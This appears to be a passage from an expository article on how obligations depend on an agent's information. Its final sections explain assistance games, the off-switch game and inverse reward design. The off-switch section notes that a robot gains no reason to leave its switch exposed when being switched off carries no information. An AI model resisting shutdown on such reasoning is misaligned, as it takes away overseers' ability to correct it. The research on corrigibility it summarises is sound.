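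Pearl puts likelihood and value on a common scale without exact figures. Each world has a surprise rank, where 0 means the world is a serious possibility and each further step makes it less likely by a large factor. It also has a utility rank, where −1 is very bad, 0 is bearable and +1 is very good. A step in utility rank represents the same large factor, so one step of surprise cancels one step of utility.

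A situation is ranked −1 if something very bad is a serious possibility. It is ranked +1 if something very good is a serious possibility and anything very bad would be surprising, and 0 if both would be surprising. When very good and very bad outcomes are both serious possibilities, the ranks don't determine which matters more. Pearl chooses to be risk-averse and ranks such a situation −1.

Write O(A|C) for "you ought to do A if C", μ for the rank of a situation, κ(·|C) for the agent's beliefs after observing C, and κ_A(·|C) for the beliefs it expects to have if it then does A. The rule is:

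O(A|C) if and only if μ(A; κ_A(·|C)) > μ(true; κ(·|C))

On the right, "true" stands for doing nothing in particular. So A is required given C if doing A ranks strictly above leaving things as they are.

In Pearl's version of the umbrella example, rain from a clear sky has surprise rank 1, and everything else is a serious possibility. Being in the rain without an umbrella has utility −1, and all other outcomes have utility 0. If the sky is cloudy and the agent does nothing, the agent may well get caught in the rain without an umbrella, so doing nothing ranks −1. Taking an umbrella rules that out and ranks 0, so the agent ought to take one. Under a clear sky, both options rank 0, and neither is required.

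Now suppose it is cloudy and the agent already has the umbrella. Doing nothing and taking the umbrella both rank 0, because either way the agent will have an umbrella if it rains. Neither is strictly better, so taking the umbrella is not required. This removes the known fact, but also the requirement to keep the umbrella, at least while the agent expects to keep it anyway. If someone else might take it, doing nothing is risky again, and holding on to the umbrella can be required.

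The rule also handles cases where the agent should change a fact it has just learned. In Pearl's second example, a robot complains that it is too dark, and another tells it to push the light switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down. At first, the darkness suggests that the switch is a normal one and is down. Once the robots know that it is up, the best explanation is that it works the other way round. Given the same information, the best-outcomes rule would require the switch to be up.

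Without information about what the agent can control, the rule produces some useless advice. If it is cloudy and the agent has no umbrella, stopping the rain would rank above doing nothing, so under the rule the agent ought to stop it. Pearl acknowledges this problem and addresses it by writing the agent's limits into the causal model as burdensome preconditions that must be met before an action has any effect.

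With more than three levels of utility, ranks can also represent the trade-off on the freeway. Suppose being hit has utility −2 and surprise rank 1. One step of surprise cancels one step of utility, which leaves −1. If staying put ranks 0 and saving five minutes is too small a gain to change the rank, running is not required. Boutilier grants that this approach supports stronger conclusions than his own but objects that it requires more from whoever supplies the ranks.

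The ranks are too coarse to capture the miners' threshold, though, because 0.89 and 0.91 are probabilities of the same order of magnitude. Blocking neither shaft is the same as doing nothing, so it can't rank above doing nothing. The rule therefore permits the rescuer to leave the shafts open but never requires it.

### Expected value in stit logic

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds probabilities to the histories and choices of stit logic. Its example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the past eight hours. He ate an hour before he arrived, but because of a mistake in his chart, the anaesthetist does not know this. She gives him the anaesthetic, and he dies.

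In their model, giving the anaesthetic has a value of 1 if his stomach is empty and −1 if it is full. Withholding it has a value of 0 either way. The anaesthetist considers an empty stomach nine times as likely as a full one, so the expected value of giving it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The logic contains three kinds of "ought", which lead to three verdicts:

| What the ought depends on | What the anaesthetist ought to do |
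|---|---|
| The facts (Horty's dominance rule) | Withhold the anaesthetic |
| What she knows (dominance in every situation she can't rule out) | Neither is required |
| Her probabilities (highest expected value) | Give the anaesthetic |

Her knowledge alone gives no verdict, because each action is better in one of the situations she can't rule out. The probabilities determine which action she ought to take. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen see the third verdict as a good reason to excuse her, although she caused the death.

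The excuse depends heavily on the chosen values. It is odd to treat a death as no worse than a successful anaesthetic is good. If the death had a value of −100, giving the anaesthetic would have an expected value of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and she would be required to withhold it. She would have to be more than 99% sure that the stomach was empty before giving it.

The same approach applies to the museum caretaker who has not heard that the police have arrested the burglar. If he assigns probability q to the burglar coming, unlocking the door for the delivery has an expected value of 12(1 − q), compared with 10 for leaving it locked. Whenever q is above 1/6, he is required to leave the door locked, whereas in Horty's fact-relative sense he ought to unlock it.

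The belief-based ought also does not require the rescuer to block the right shaft. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen show that an agent ought, in this sense, to bring something about only if it can do so knowingly. The agent also always knows what it ought to do in this sense.

This logic handles known facts less well, because it implies that an agent ought to see to whatever the agent knows is settled. An agent ought to see to it that A if, at the present moment and every moment the agent can't distinguish from it, A is true on every history in every choice with the highest expected value. If the agent knows that A is settled, A is true on all of those histories, whatever the values and probabilities are. The anaesthetist knows that the patient needs surgery, so by this logic she ought to see to it that he needs surgery. This result is an axiom for the knowledge-based ought and follows from the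 definition for the belief-based one.

The patient's full stomach is settled, so under the fact-relative ought the anaesthetist ought to see to it that he has eaten. The belief-based ought avoids this absurdity because, for all she knows, he has fasted. But the old problem remains when the agent knows that something is settled. Van Berkel and Lyon's deliberative condition suggests removing these cases by requiring A only if the agent does not know that A is settled.

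### Attaching obligations to actions

In Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, known facts can't be obligations because only actions can. The logic writes O(α|φ) for "the agent ought to perform action α under the condition φ". This is true if two things hold:

- the agent can perform α, and φ is true afterwards
- no alternative to α has a higher expected value

In this logic, the expected value of an action is the average value of the worlds the agent would consider possible after taking it. For the miners, the averages are 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so the rescuer ought to block neither. The logic gives every possible world the same weight, which suits an even chance but not a chance of 0.95. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work.

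A known fact such as "the mine is about to flood" can appear only as φ. "She ought to block neither shaft, given that the mine is about to flood" is true because she can leave both open, the mine is about to flood, and no other action has a higher expected value. The flood is a condition of the obligation, much as rain was for the office robot.

But the definition only requires that the condition be true, not that the agent know it. Suppose the miners are in A. Blocking neither shaft still has the highest expected value on the rescuer's information, so "she ought to block A, given that they are in A" is false, and "she ought to block neither, given that they are in A" is true. The argument by cases fails because its conditional premises are false when "ought" depends on what the rescuer knows. To say what she should do if she found the miners, we have to add an action that gives her that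 information.

### When the agent has to find out more

Suppose the rescuer can find out where the miners are before she places the sandbags. If both shafts are equally likely, looking first and then blocking the right one saves all ten miners, while acting at once saves nine. She should therefore look first unless she expects the delay to lose more than one life on average. If she already thinks the miners are in A with probability 0.95, acting at once saves 9.5 on average, so looking first would save only 0.5 more.

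Unreliable information may be worth nothing. If she starts out thinking the two shafts are equally likely, a report that is right 80% of the time would leave her 80% sure of a shaft. That is below the 90% threshold, so she would block neither whatever the report said. A report that is right 95% of the time would lead her to block the shaft it names, saving 9.5 miners on average, which is 0.5 more than if she blocked neither.

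Boutilier gives a version of this test that doesn't use numbers. For a cautious agent, an observation has value if at least one of its possible results would rule out an action that is currently among the best. In the umbrella example, the cautious agent takes its umbrella when it knows nothing about the weather. Seeing a clear sky would rule out rain, so the agent could leave the umbrella at home. An optimistic agent already plans to leave it, so only a forecast of rain would change its plan.

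He adds that no observation is guaranteed to change a cautious decision, since one of the results may confirm it. The miners case is a counterexample, because the cautious rescuer plans to block neither shaft but will change her plan whichever shaft she finds the miners in.

Observations can also be valuable only in combination. If a bridge is safe only when both its cables are sound, a cautious traveller who checks just one will stay off the bridge whatever she finds, because the other might be broken. Checking both could show that the bridge is safe, but an agent that considers one observation at a time would never check either cable. Boutilier therefore treats value as a property of sets of observations.

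Whether the rescuer is required to look depends on what they will do afterwards, because looking into a shaft saves nobody by itself. Pearl notes that his rule for single actions doesn't suit every action, because agents take some steps only to make later ones possible. The rescuer therefore has to compare policies. "Look, then block the shaft where the miners are" is better than "block neither" if looking does less harm than the loss of one life. In that case, the rescuer is required to look because looking is part of the better policy.

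An agent can't escape an information-relative requirement simply by staying ignorant. If looking takes little effort and could change what she does, she is already required to look, given the information she has. Fact-relative requirements can't explain this, because given all the facts, it is best to block the correct shaft immediately, and looking first only wastes time.

Sometimes the agent has information that someone else needs. In Cignarale's second example, Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug works almost every time, unless the patient has an allergy that makes it useless. The second works 40% of the time, with or without the allergy. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy, but Alice does not. Alice thinks the allergy is as likely as not, so she expects the first drug to work 50% of the time and chooses it, and the treatment will fail. If Bethany tells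 her about the allergy, Alice will choose the second drug, which has a 40% chance of working.

Bethany plainly ought to tell Alice, but the logic supports this less directly than the example suggests. It compares Bethany's options before Alice has chosen a drug, when the outcomes Bethany considers possible are worth 0 and 40 whether or not she speaks. Both options average 20, so their expected values are equal. Cignarale's formula distinguishes them by adding the condition that Alice comes to know about the allergy. To derive Bethany's duty from the values alone, the logic would have to let her predict which drug Alice will choose in each case.

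## Whether having a goal makes its means required

An agent usually knows its own goals, and people often infer from a goal that the means to it are required. If you want to catch the last train and only the six o'clock bus gets you there in time, you must take that bus. But suppose a man intends to kill his rival and knows he can do it only with a large dose of poison. By the same reasoning, he must give the large dose.

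Most people would reject that conclusion. Yet the poisoner does seem to make some kind of mistake if he intends to kill but measures out a dose he knows is too small. An account of goals and means has to explain both reactions.

### What every successful plan contains

Automated planning has an exact definition of a necessary means. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a *landmark* as a fact that is true at some point, including the start and the end, in every sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. For the father who has to get his daughter's present home and wrapped, "the father has the present" is a landmark, because no plan works unless he has it at some point.

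Since i can be 0, every fact that is true at the start is also a landmark. If the father's front door is green when he sets out, a green front door is part of every successful plan. Known facts therefore count as necessary means. Hoffmann and colleagues note that such facts are trivially landmarks, and a planner can ignore most of them because they require no action.

But the agent can't ignore every fact that is already true. Suppose the father needs scissors to wrap the present and already has a pair. If he gives them away on his way to the post office, the plan fails. Hoffmann and colleagues also define orders between landmarks, which help to find such cases. In one kind of order, landmark L is always true immediately before landmark L′ first becomes true, whatever actions the agent uses to achieve L′. The father must have scissors immediately before the present becomes wrapped, so he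 has to keep them until then. He could paint the door red without spoiling the plan, so no such order involves its colour. This test is informative only for facts that some available action could change, because a fact that is already true and can't change will be true before any landmark is achieved.

If no plan reaches the goal, every fact is a landmark, because no successful plan lacks it. A rule that required all the necessary means to every goal would therefore require absurd things of anyone with an impossible goal. Landmarks are also hard to identify. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a plan exists. An agent may therefore be wrong about which means are necessary, and many philosophical principles about means refer to the agent's beliefs for this reason.

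When outcomes are uncertain, the definition needs a small change. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) defines a landmark as a condition that is true at some time in every history that reaches the goal, whatever policy the agent follows. Buying a ticket is therefore a landmark for winning a lottery, even though nearly every ticket loses.

Planners use landmarks as subgoals because this can greatly reduce the search. If each state has ten possible next steps and the goal is twelve steps away, a blind search may have to examine about 10¹² sequences. With a landmark every three steps, four searches of about 1,000 sequences each are enough in the best case. But as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent can achieve one landmark in a way that puts the goal out of reach, so even for a planner, a necessary means is not always worth pursuing for its own sake. Their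 planner, LAMP, therefore gives weight α to reaching the next landmark and weight 1 − α to reaching the final goal. It did significantly better than a standard planner in five of six test domains, but the best value of α varied from problem to problem.

### The poisoner's dose

The argument about the poisoner has two premises:

1. If you intend an end, you ought to take the means necessary for it.
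2. The poisoner intends to kill his rival, and a large dose is necessary for that.
3. So he ought to give a large dose.

In a planning-based account, a poisoner's goal of killing his rival can appear in two places. It can determine the ranking of worlds, and the fact that he has it is also part of what he knows. If his own wishes determine the ranking, he gives a large dose in all the best worlds, so the account requires the dose, but only in the sense that he can't achieve his goal without it. If the law determines the ranking, he gives no poison in any of the best worlds, and his wish to see the rival dead is only a fact about the situation.

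Formal systems often leave their users to decide whether having a goal makes its means required. Kowalski and Satoh's *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* treats obligations as preferred ways of satisfying goals, which may belong to a person, a society or an authority. Their system finds means by reasoning backwards from goals. Given the rule "the driver is alerted if you press the alarm button", an agent that wants to alert the driver derives the subgoal of pressing the button. Another rule makes anyone who misuses the button liable to a £50 penalty. The penalty is meant as a deterrent, but Kowalski and Satoh observe that someone who perversely wanted it could reason backwards in the same way and derive the subgoal of misusing the button.

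Kowalski and Satoh's definition also has the problem that it makes known facts obligatory. A proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the best models of the goals, and every fact in the agent's database is true in all of those models, so if the database records a fire, the fire is obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh put more weight on satisfying goals than on deriving such obligations, and an agent that uses their system to choose actions would not try to start the fire.

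#### Wide scope

The philosopher John Broome avoids the conclusion about the dose by changing the first premise. On his *wide-scope* reading, "ought" applies to the whole conditional, so you ought either to intend the means you believe necessary for an end or not to intend that end. The poisoner can satisfy this requirement by giving up his plan, so it does not follow that he ought to give the large dose. He still makes a mistake if he intends to kill but deliberately prepares too little poison, because he then has a combination of attitudes that the requirement forbids.

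This works only if the comparison includes worlds where he has given up the plan. Suppose that in all the best worlds compared, he satisfies the wide-scope requirement by either lacking the intention or giving the large dose. The best-outcomes rule compares only worlds that fit what he knows, and he knows that he has the intention. He therefore gives the dose in all the best worlds, and the rule requires it. Boutilier's repair avoids this result if the poisoner can give up his intention, because the intention is then not a fixed fact. If he can't give it up, the sensible verdict is that he should leave the poison alone and be incoherent, so other requirements must sometimes outweigh the requirement to be coherent.

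Another objection is that the wide-scope requirement treats every way of complying with it alike, though they don't seem equally reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways: intend the means, drop the end, or abandon the belief that the means is necessary. The poisoner could become coherent by talking himself into believing that a small dose is deadly. A defender of wide scope can reply that a separate requirement, to believe what the evidence supports, rules this out.

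It is harder to say why the poisoner should be coherent at all. In *Explaining the Instrumental Principle* (2012), Way argues that defenders of the wide-scope view struggle to give a reason against intending an end without intending the necessary means, because the view applies the principle to all agents. The poisoner's incoherence may save his rival's life, and it is hard to name a reason for him to avoid it.

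#### Narrow scope

On the *narrow-scope* reading, "ought" applies only to the second half of the conditional. If you intend the end, then you ought to take the means. This makes the argument about the poisoner valid, so anyone who wants to reject its conclusion has to weaken "ought".

Mark Schroeder's version does this with reasons. *Instrumental Mythology* distinguishes a reason to make the whole conditional "if you have the end, you take the means" true from a reason to take the means, which a person has if they have the end. On the second view, the poisoner has a reason to give the large dose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender can accept such a result by replying that much stronger reasons outweigh this one, and that it sounds odd to mention it because people don't normally mention reasons that carry so little weight.

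This view fits harmless goals well. Someone who wants to learn the piano has a reason, which other people lack, to find a teacher. But if a goal can give someone a reason, it matters how they came to have the goal. Michael Bratman pointed out in the 1980s that if intentions create reasons, people can create reasons simply by making up their minds, which is known as the *bootstrapping* problem. Suppose a commuter has slightly better reasons to take the train than to drive, but decides on a whim to drive. If that decision adds a reason to drive, the commuter may then have better reasons to drive than to take the train, just because of a whim.

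Defenders of wide scope count the bootstrapping problem in their favour, since their requirement never creates a reason for the means alone. The two sides also disagree about how to read Kant, who held that whoever wills an end wills the necessary means. Schroeder reads Kant as holding the narrow view and offers a reply to the problem on his behalf. In *Were Kant's hypothetical imperatives wide-scope oughts?*, Rippon argues that this reply does not fully solve the problem and that Kant held the wide view.

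Intentions can matter without adding reasons. *Deontic Modality in Rationality and Reasoning* (Marra, 2019) describes Bratman's view that a goal in a plan is a commitment that shapes deliberation before the agent acts. Someone committed to repaying a friend no longer considers spending all her money or leaving the country. The commitment narrows the options she weighs, but it need not give her more reason to choose any of them.

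#### Transmission

Benjamin Kiesewetter defends a principle based on what an agent ought to do rather than what the agent intends. *Transmission Failures* (White, 2016) formulates it as the claim that if you ought to do something, you ought to take any means necessary for you to do it. A nurse who ought to save a poisoned patient, and can do so only with an antidote, ought to give the antidote. The principle does not require the poisoner to give the dose, because he ought not to kill his rival.

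The means in this principle are things the agent does. If any landmark could count as a means, a familiar paradox would follow. Kowalski and Satoh describe it with a case in which Smith has been robbed and Jones ought to help him. Helping a robbery victim entails that there has been a robbery, so if requirements extend to everything they entail, Smith ought to have been robbed. Transmission avoids this conclusion because the robbery is not something Jones does in order to help.

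Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if other principles direct us to adopt certain ends. But many ends are optional. Nobody is required to learn the piano, so a requirement transmitted from the end to the means can't explain what is wrong with someone who intends to learn, knows that this takes practice and never intends to practise. A defender of transmission could add a separate demand for coherence. A more radical response is to deny that there is anything distinctive to explain. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* argues that we can do without instrumental rationality altogether.

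The views lead to these verdicts on the poisoner:

| View | What it implies for someone who intends an end | The large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | They ought to intend the means, drop the end or stop believing that the means is necessary | Not required, since he can drop his plan |
| Narrow scope with "ought" | They ought to take the means | Required |
| Narrow scope with reasons | They have a reason to take the means | He has a reason to give it, but stronger reasons outweigh it |
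| Transmission | They ought to take the means if they ought to achieve the end | Not required |

### Arabella and two kinds of detachment

Boutilier's logic of conditional preference has a counterpart to each side of this debate. It accepts a step called *preferential detachment*, in which I(B|A) means that B holds in the best A-worlds:

I(B|A) and I(A) entail I(B)

In this logic, if ideally A, and ideally B given A, then ideally B. This resembles transmission, because the preference for B comes from a preference for A. *Factual detachment*, which would derive "ideally B" from "ideally B given A" and the mere fact that A is true, is invalid in this logic. The narrow-scope view relies on this kind of step when it derives a requirement from the fact that someone has an end.

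A logic can't simply accept both preferential and factual detachment. Suppose that ideally Arabella buys a train ticket, and that if she buys it, ideally she calls her grandmother. Preferential detachment then implies that ideally she calls. But suppose also that she doesn't buy the ticket, and that if she doesn't buy it, ideally she doesn't call. Factual detachment then implies that ideally she doesn't call, which contradicts the first result.

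Without factual detachment, there is no contradiction. "Ideally she calls" describes the best worlds overall, while what she should do now depends on the best worlds compatible with the facts. Boutilier's logic therefore still determines what she should do given the facts, but by applying the ranking again rather than by combining a conditional with a fact.

Boutilier presents this as an answer to the philosophers Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer, who objected that logics of this type provide no way to derive actual obligations from conditional ones. The drawback of his answer is that every fact counts, including irrelevant ones. Suppose the agent that has to paint a blemished part learns which warehouse the part is going to. It can no longer conclude that it should paint the part, because the stated preference doesn't rule out an exception for that warehouse. System Z restores the conclusion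 by assuming that the user has no preferences beyond the stated ones.

A paradox about murder shows why the agent's control matters. In Kowalski and Satoh's version, people ought not to kill, but if they do kill, they ought to kill gently. Smith is going to kill Jones. By factual detachment, Smith ought to kill Jones gently, and since killing gently entails killing, Smith ought to kill Jones.

Under Boutilier's repaired rule, the planned killing is not a fixed fact while Smith can still stop. Smith doesn't kill Jones in the best worlds open to him, so the rule requires him not to kill Jones. The condition about gentleness matters only once he can no longer prevent the death. If he has already given Jones a poison that has no antidote, for example, the rule may require him to relieve Jones's pain. Likewise, as long as the poisoner can give up his intention, it should not help determine what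 he is required to do.

### Thinking what to do

Allan Gibbard explains "ought" in terms of plans. Marra quotes him as writing, "Thinking what I ought to do amounts to thinking what to do." These plans cover other people's situations as well as the planner's own. Stovall, in *Understanding What We Ought and Shall Do*, describes Gibbard's main device, the *hyperplan*, as a complete plan that settles how to act in any choice anyone could face. It covers, for example, what to do if one were Caesar about to cross the Rubicon. Gibbard pairs each hyperplan with a complete possible world, which keeps the facts separate from the plans.

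Because of this separation, known facts do not become requirements. Part of the plan applies only if Caesar is at the river, but getting him there isn't part of the plan. The poisoner's goal is the same kind of condition. Someone who wonders what the poisoner ought to do plans for being in the poisoner's position, including his hatred of the rival, and that plan may be to pour the poison away.

The approach can still account for necessary means. In Stovall's version, a person chooses an action *single-mindedly* if she rejects every action that is incompatible with it. She chooses *indifferently* if she could have picked some incompatible action without changing any of her single-minded choices. If she thinks that she ought to go to a lecture but may sit at the front or the back, she plans single-mindedly to go and indifferently where to sit. She therefore rejects staying at home and any other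 action that would keep her from the lecture. This applies only to someone who plans for the goal herself. For example, a person who would pour the poison away has no reason to reject a small dose in favour of a large one.

Bratman and Broome object that Gibbard ties "ought" too closely to planning. Marra illustrates this with someone who sincerely believes that she ought to repay her friend Ann €10 today but decides to spend all her money at the cinema. Something is wrong with this combination, but it is possible, and it would not be if believing that she ought to repay Ann were simply planning to repay her. Stovall solves a version of this problem with two hyperplans, one for what people ought to do and one for what they intend, so that "We ought to do it, and we shall not" is consistent.

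#### From oughts to goals

Broome concludes that the combination is irrational but possible. It violates the principle of *enkrasia*. In the form that Marra takes from Horty, if an agent believes that she ought to do something, then doing it is a goal in her plan. The principle covers only what the agent believes is up to her, so someone who thinks that she ought to be punished need not plan to be punished. The argument about the poisoner derives requirements from goals, whereas enkrasia derives goals from what the agent believes she ought to do.

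The unrestricted principle fails when oughts conflict. Suppose the same person has also promised to go to the cinema with Barbara and can't afford to do both. She may believe she ought to keep each commitment, but she can't sensibly plan to keep both if she believes they are incompatible. Marra's logic allows oughts to conflict but requires goals to be jointly achievable according to the agent's beliefs. An agent can therefore believe she ought to do something without having it as a goal.

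Marra then separates *basic oughts*, with which the agent starts deliberating, from *derived oughts*, which follow from them. If the agent's goal is to repay Ann and a trip to the cinema would make that impossible, she has a derived ought not to go. Staying away is a condition of reaching her goal, not a goal in itself. If Barbara offers to pay for both tickets, the derived ought disappears, but the goal of repaying Ann remains. Marra proves more generally that goals are more stable than derived oughts when the agent's options change.

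In this logic, something is a derived ought if it holds in every course of events that achieves the agent's goals. If she believes that it will rain tonight whatever she does, it rains in all of those courses, so it ought to rain. The same result was a problem for the best-outcomes rule, but it does little harm here because Enkrasia applies only to basic oughts, so the agent never acquires rain as a goal.

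Enkrasia applies whether or not the beliefs are sound. If the poisoner sincerely believes that he ought to kill his rival, he is irrational under this principle unless he plans to do it. On a wide-scope reading, he can also comply by giving up the belief, which is what he should do.

### Professor Procrastinate

The goals in these cases were facts about the agent's present state of mind. Agents may also know what they will do later, and this raises a question about means even when the end is a good one. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the best-known example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and he is able to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off and never write it, and he knows this. Suppose the values are:

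| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that a less qualified colleague writes it | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

*Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. *Actualists* compare what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 6, so he ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter defend the actualist verdict, but they also hold that he ought to accept and write, since doing both would have the best result, even though he ought not to accept.

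That contradicts transmission, because accepting is a necessary means to accepting and writing. Broome has a similar example, in which you ought to see a doctor and must take a day off work to do so, but if you took the day off you would stay at home and worry. White reports that Kiesewetter's defence of transmission against such cases relies on two principles. Roughly, Joint Satisfiability is the principle that a person can do everything she ought to do, and Reason Transmission is the principle that a reason for an end is also a reason for the necessary means.

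Joint Satisfiability alone would show only that the professor can't be required to decline while also being required to accept and write. The further conclusion that he ought to accept depends on Reason Transmission. White argues that neither principle holds in the unqualified form that Kiesewetter needs. If White is right, the defence fails, though Reason Transmission might still hold in most ordinary cases.

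Planning-based accounts disagree about the professor too, depending on how they treat his forecast:

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Best-outcomes rule, with the forecast among the known facts | He must decline, and he must not write the review |
| Boutilier's repaired rule, if writing counts as something he controls | He must accept and write |
| Boutilier's repaired rule, if his failure to write counts as fixed | He must decline |
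| Horty's dominance rule | Neither accepting nor declining is required |

The best-outcomes rule goes further than actualism. If Professor Procrastinate knows that he won't write the review, the rule requires him, on that basis alone, not to write it, whereas Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to accept and write it. Dominance doesn't settle whether he should accept, because accepting could lead to the best history or the worst, while declining leads to something in between.

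Actualists object that possibilists give bad advice. An editor who knows the professor well would much rather he declined, and if he accepts, as possibilists advise, he brings about the worst result. Possibilists can answer that they advise him to accept *and write*, and that he ignores half of this advice. They can also add a conditional requirement that he decline if he is not going to write the review. This has the same form as the requirement that Arabella not call if she doesn't buy a ticket, and it likewise doesn't entail that he ought to decline.

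But the order of events makes the professor's case harder. It can be settled that Arabella has no ticket before she has to decide about the call. The professor can't treat his failure to write the review as a fixed fact, because he has to answer the invitation before that failure is settled.

Possibilists object that actualism lets people off because of their own faults. A reliable colleague in the same position ought to accept, while the professor is excused because he is lazy. More disturbingly, suppose the poisoner would poison a whole family if he didn't poison his rival, although he could easily refrain from both. The actualist comparison then favours poisoning the rival. Actualists can reply that he also ought to poison nobody, so he does wrong and is open to blame whichever murder he chooses. But they still have to accept that, of the two options, he ought to poison the rival.

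The professor may also be unsure whether he would write the review after accepting. If the probability that he would is q, accepting has an expected value of 10q, which beats declining only when q is above 0.6. This calculation treats his later conduct as outside his control, but he can affect it now. He could ask for an early deadline, or promise a colleague a draft by Friday.

The philosopher Douglas Portmore's *securitism* takes account of this by making what an agent ought to do depend on what he can ensure through the intentions he forms now. The professor ought to accept the review if a firm resolution today would get it written, and decline if he would put it off however firmly he resolved to write it. Lazy people can still be required to do less than diligent people, but only when nothing they could decide now would make them do the work.

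## What is required when the stated objective is itself uncertain

Unlike Professor Procrastinate, an agent that works for someone else often doesn't know which result would be best. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, and the goal it receives, as an instruction or a reward function, is the *stated objective*. The principal may want something else. Suppose a robot is told to tidy a desk and finds a pile of papers on it. The instruction seems to favour binning them, but the principal may need them tomorrow.

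If the robot takes the stated objective as its ranking of outcomes, every top-ranked outcome has a bare desk, so the robot must remove the papers. It can instead treat the instruction as evidence of how the principal ranks outcomes. Its belief state then covers what the principal wants as well as where things are.

### When to ask about the papers

Let p be the probability that the papers are rubbish. Binning them is worth 2 if they are rubbish and −20 if the principal needs them, and leaving them is worth 0. A question costs 0.5 because it interrupts the principal. Suppose she answers correctly and the robot does as she says:

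| Action | Papers are rubbish | Papers are needed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin them | 2 | −20 | 22p − 20 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2p − 0.5 |

Asking beats leaving when 2p − 0.5 > 0, which means p is above 0.25. Asking beats binning when 2p − 0.5 > 22p − 20, which means p is below 0.975. The robot is therefore required to ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.975.

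If the robot has nobody to ask, it should bin the papers when p is above 10/11, or about 0.909. At p = 0.95 it is sure enough to act alone, but asking is still better (1.4 against 0.9) because of the value of information, as when the rescuer looks into a shaft before placing the sandbags. If the loss from binning needed papers were 200 instead of 20, the upper limit for asking would rise to 0.9975 and the lower limit would stay at 0.25. If asking a question reduced the payoff by more than about 1.82, it would never be the best choice.

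### Assistance games

The theory behind this calculation is about a decade old and predates today's language-model agents. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described helping someone as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Such games are now usually called assistance games. They work like this:

1. Chance determines the initial state of the world and a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants.
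2. The human observes θ. The robot has only a prior, a probability for each value θ might have.
3. At each step, both players see the state and act, and each sees what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

The robot maximises the human's expected total reward without knowing θ. It can learn what the human wants without coming to want the same things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot learning that people want coffee in the morning, when nobody wants the robot to want coffee. The robot's goal never changes, and observing the human only tells it more about how to achieve that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players can act optimally based only on the current state, the robot's beliefs about θ and, for the human, θ itself.

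Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the human considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot might take two paperclips as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own output but gains 3.2 on the robot's. A robot that assumed she was maximizing only the value of her own output would misinterpret her choice.

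#### Waiting for permission

The same approach gives a robot a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then:

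Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

For the papers, U is 2 or −20. If the robot holds them over the bin and waits, it gains 2p compared with leaving them on the desk and 20(1 − p) compared with binning them outright. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, so it is positive unless the robot is certain, when it is zero. If waiting reduces utility by 0.5, it is best when Δ is above 0.5, so p must again be between 0.25 and 0.975.

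The argument depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If lightning might trip the switch, the robot learns nothing about U from being switched off, and it has no reason to leave the switch exposed.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

Engineers often state an objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat even this as an observation of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. The robot reasons backwards from her choice:

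1. The designer has a true reward function w\* and writes down a proxy, w̃, for a training environment M.
2. The probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β × the expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M). The number β measures how good she is at choosing.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that w\* is her true reward function, given w̃ and M, is proportional to the probability in step 2, normalised over the proxies she could have written, times the prior probability of w\*.
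4. The robot makes a plan that takes account of many candidates for w\*.

Suppose the designer of the desk robot rewarded bare surfaces, but tested the robot only on desks with wrappers and empty cups. A reward function that also penalised binning documents would have led to the same behaviour on those desks. The robot therefore learns nothing about documents from her choice, and p stays at its prior value.

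If a robot maximises expected reward and can't learn any more about the reward, its uncertainty makes no difference to its plan, which is the same as if it were certain of the average reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the candidate reward functions instead, and tested this on simulated maps. The designer's reward function covered grass, dirt and a target, but she had forgotten lava, which made up 5% of the test maps. Robots that took her reward function literally often drove into the lava. Those that used inverse reward design avoided it reliably when they had a sensor for each terrain.

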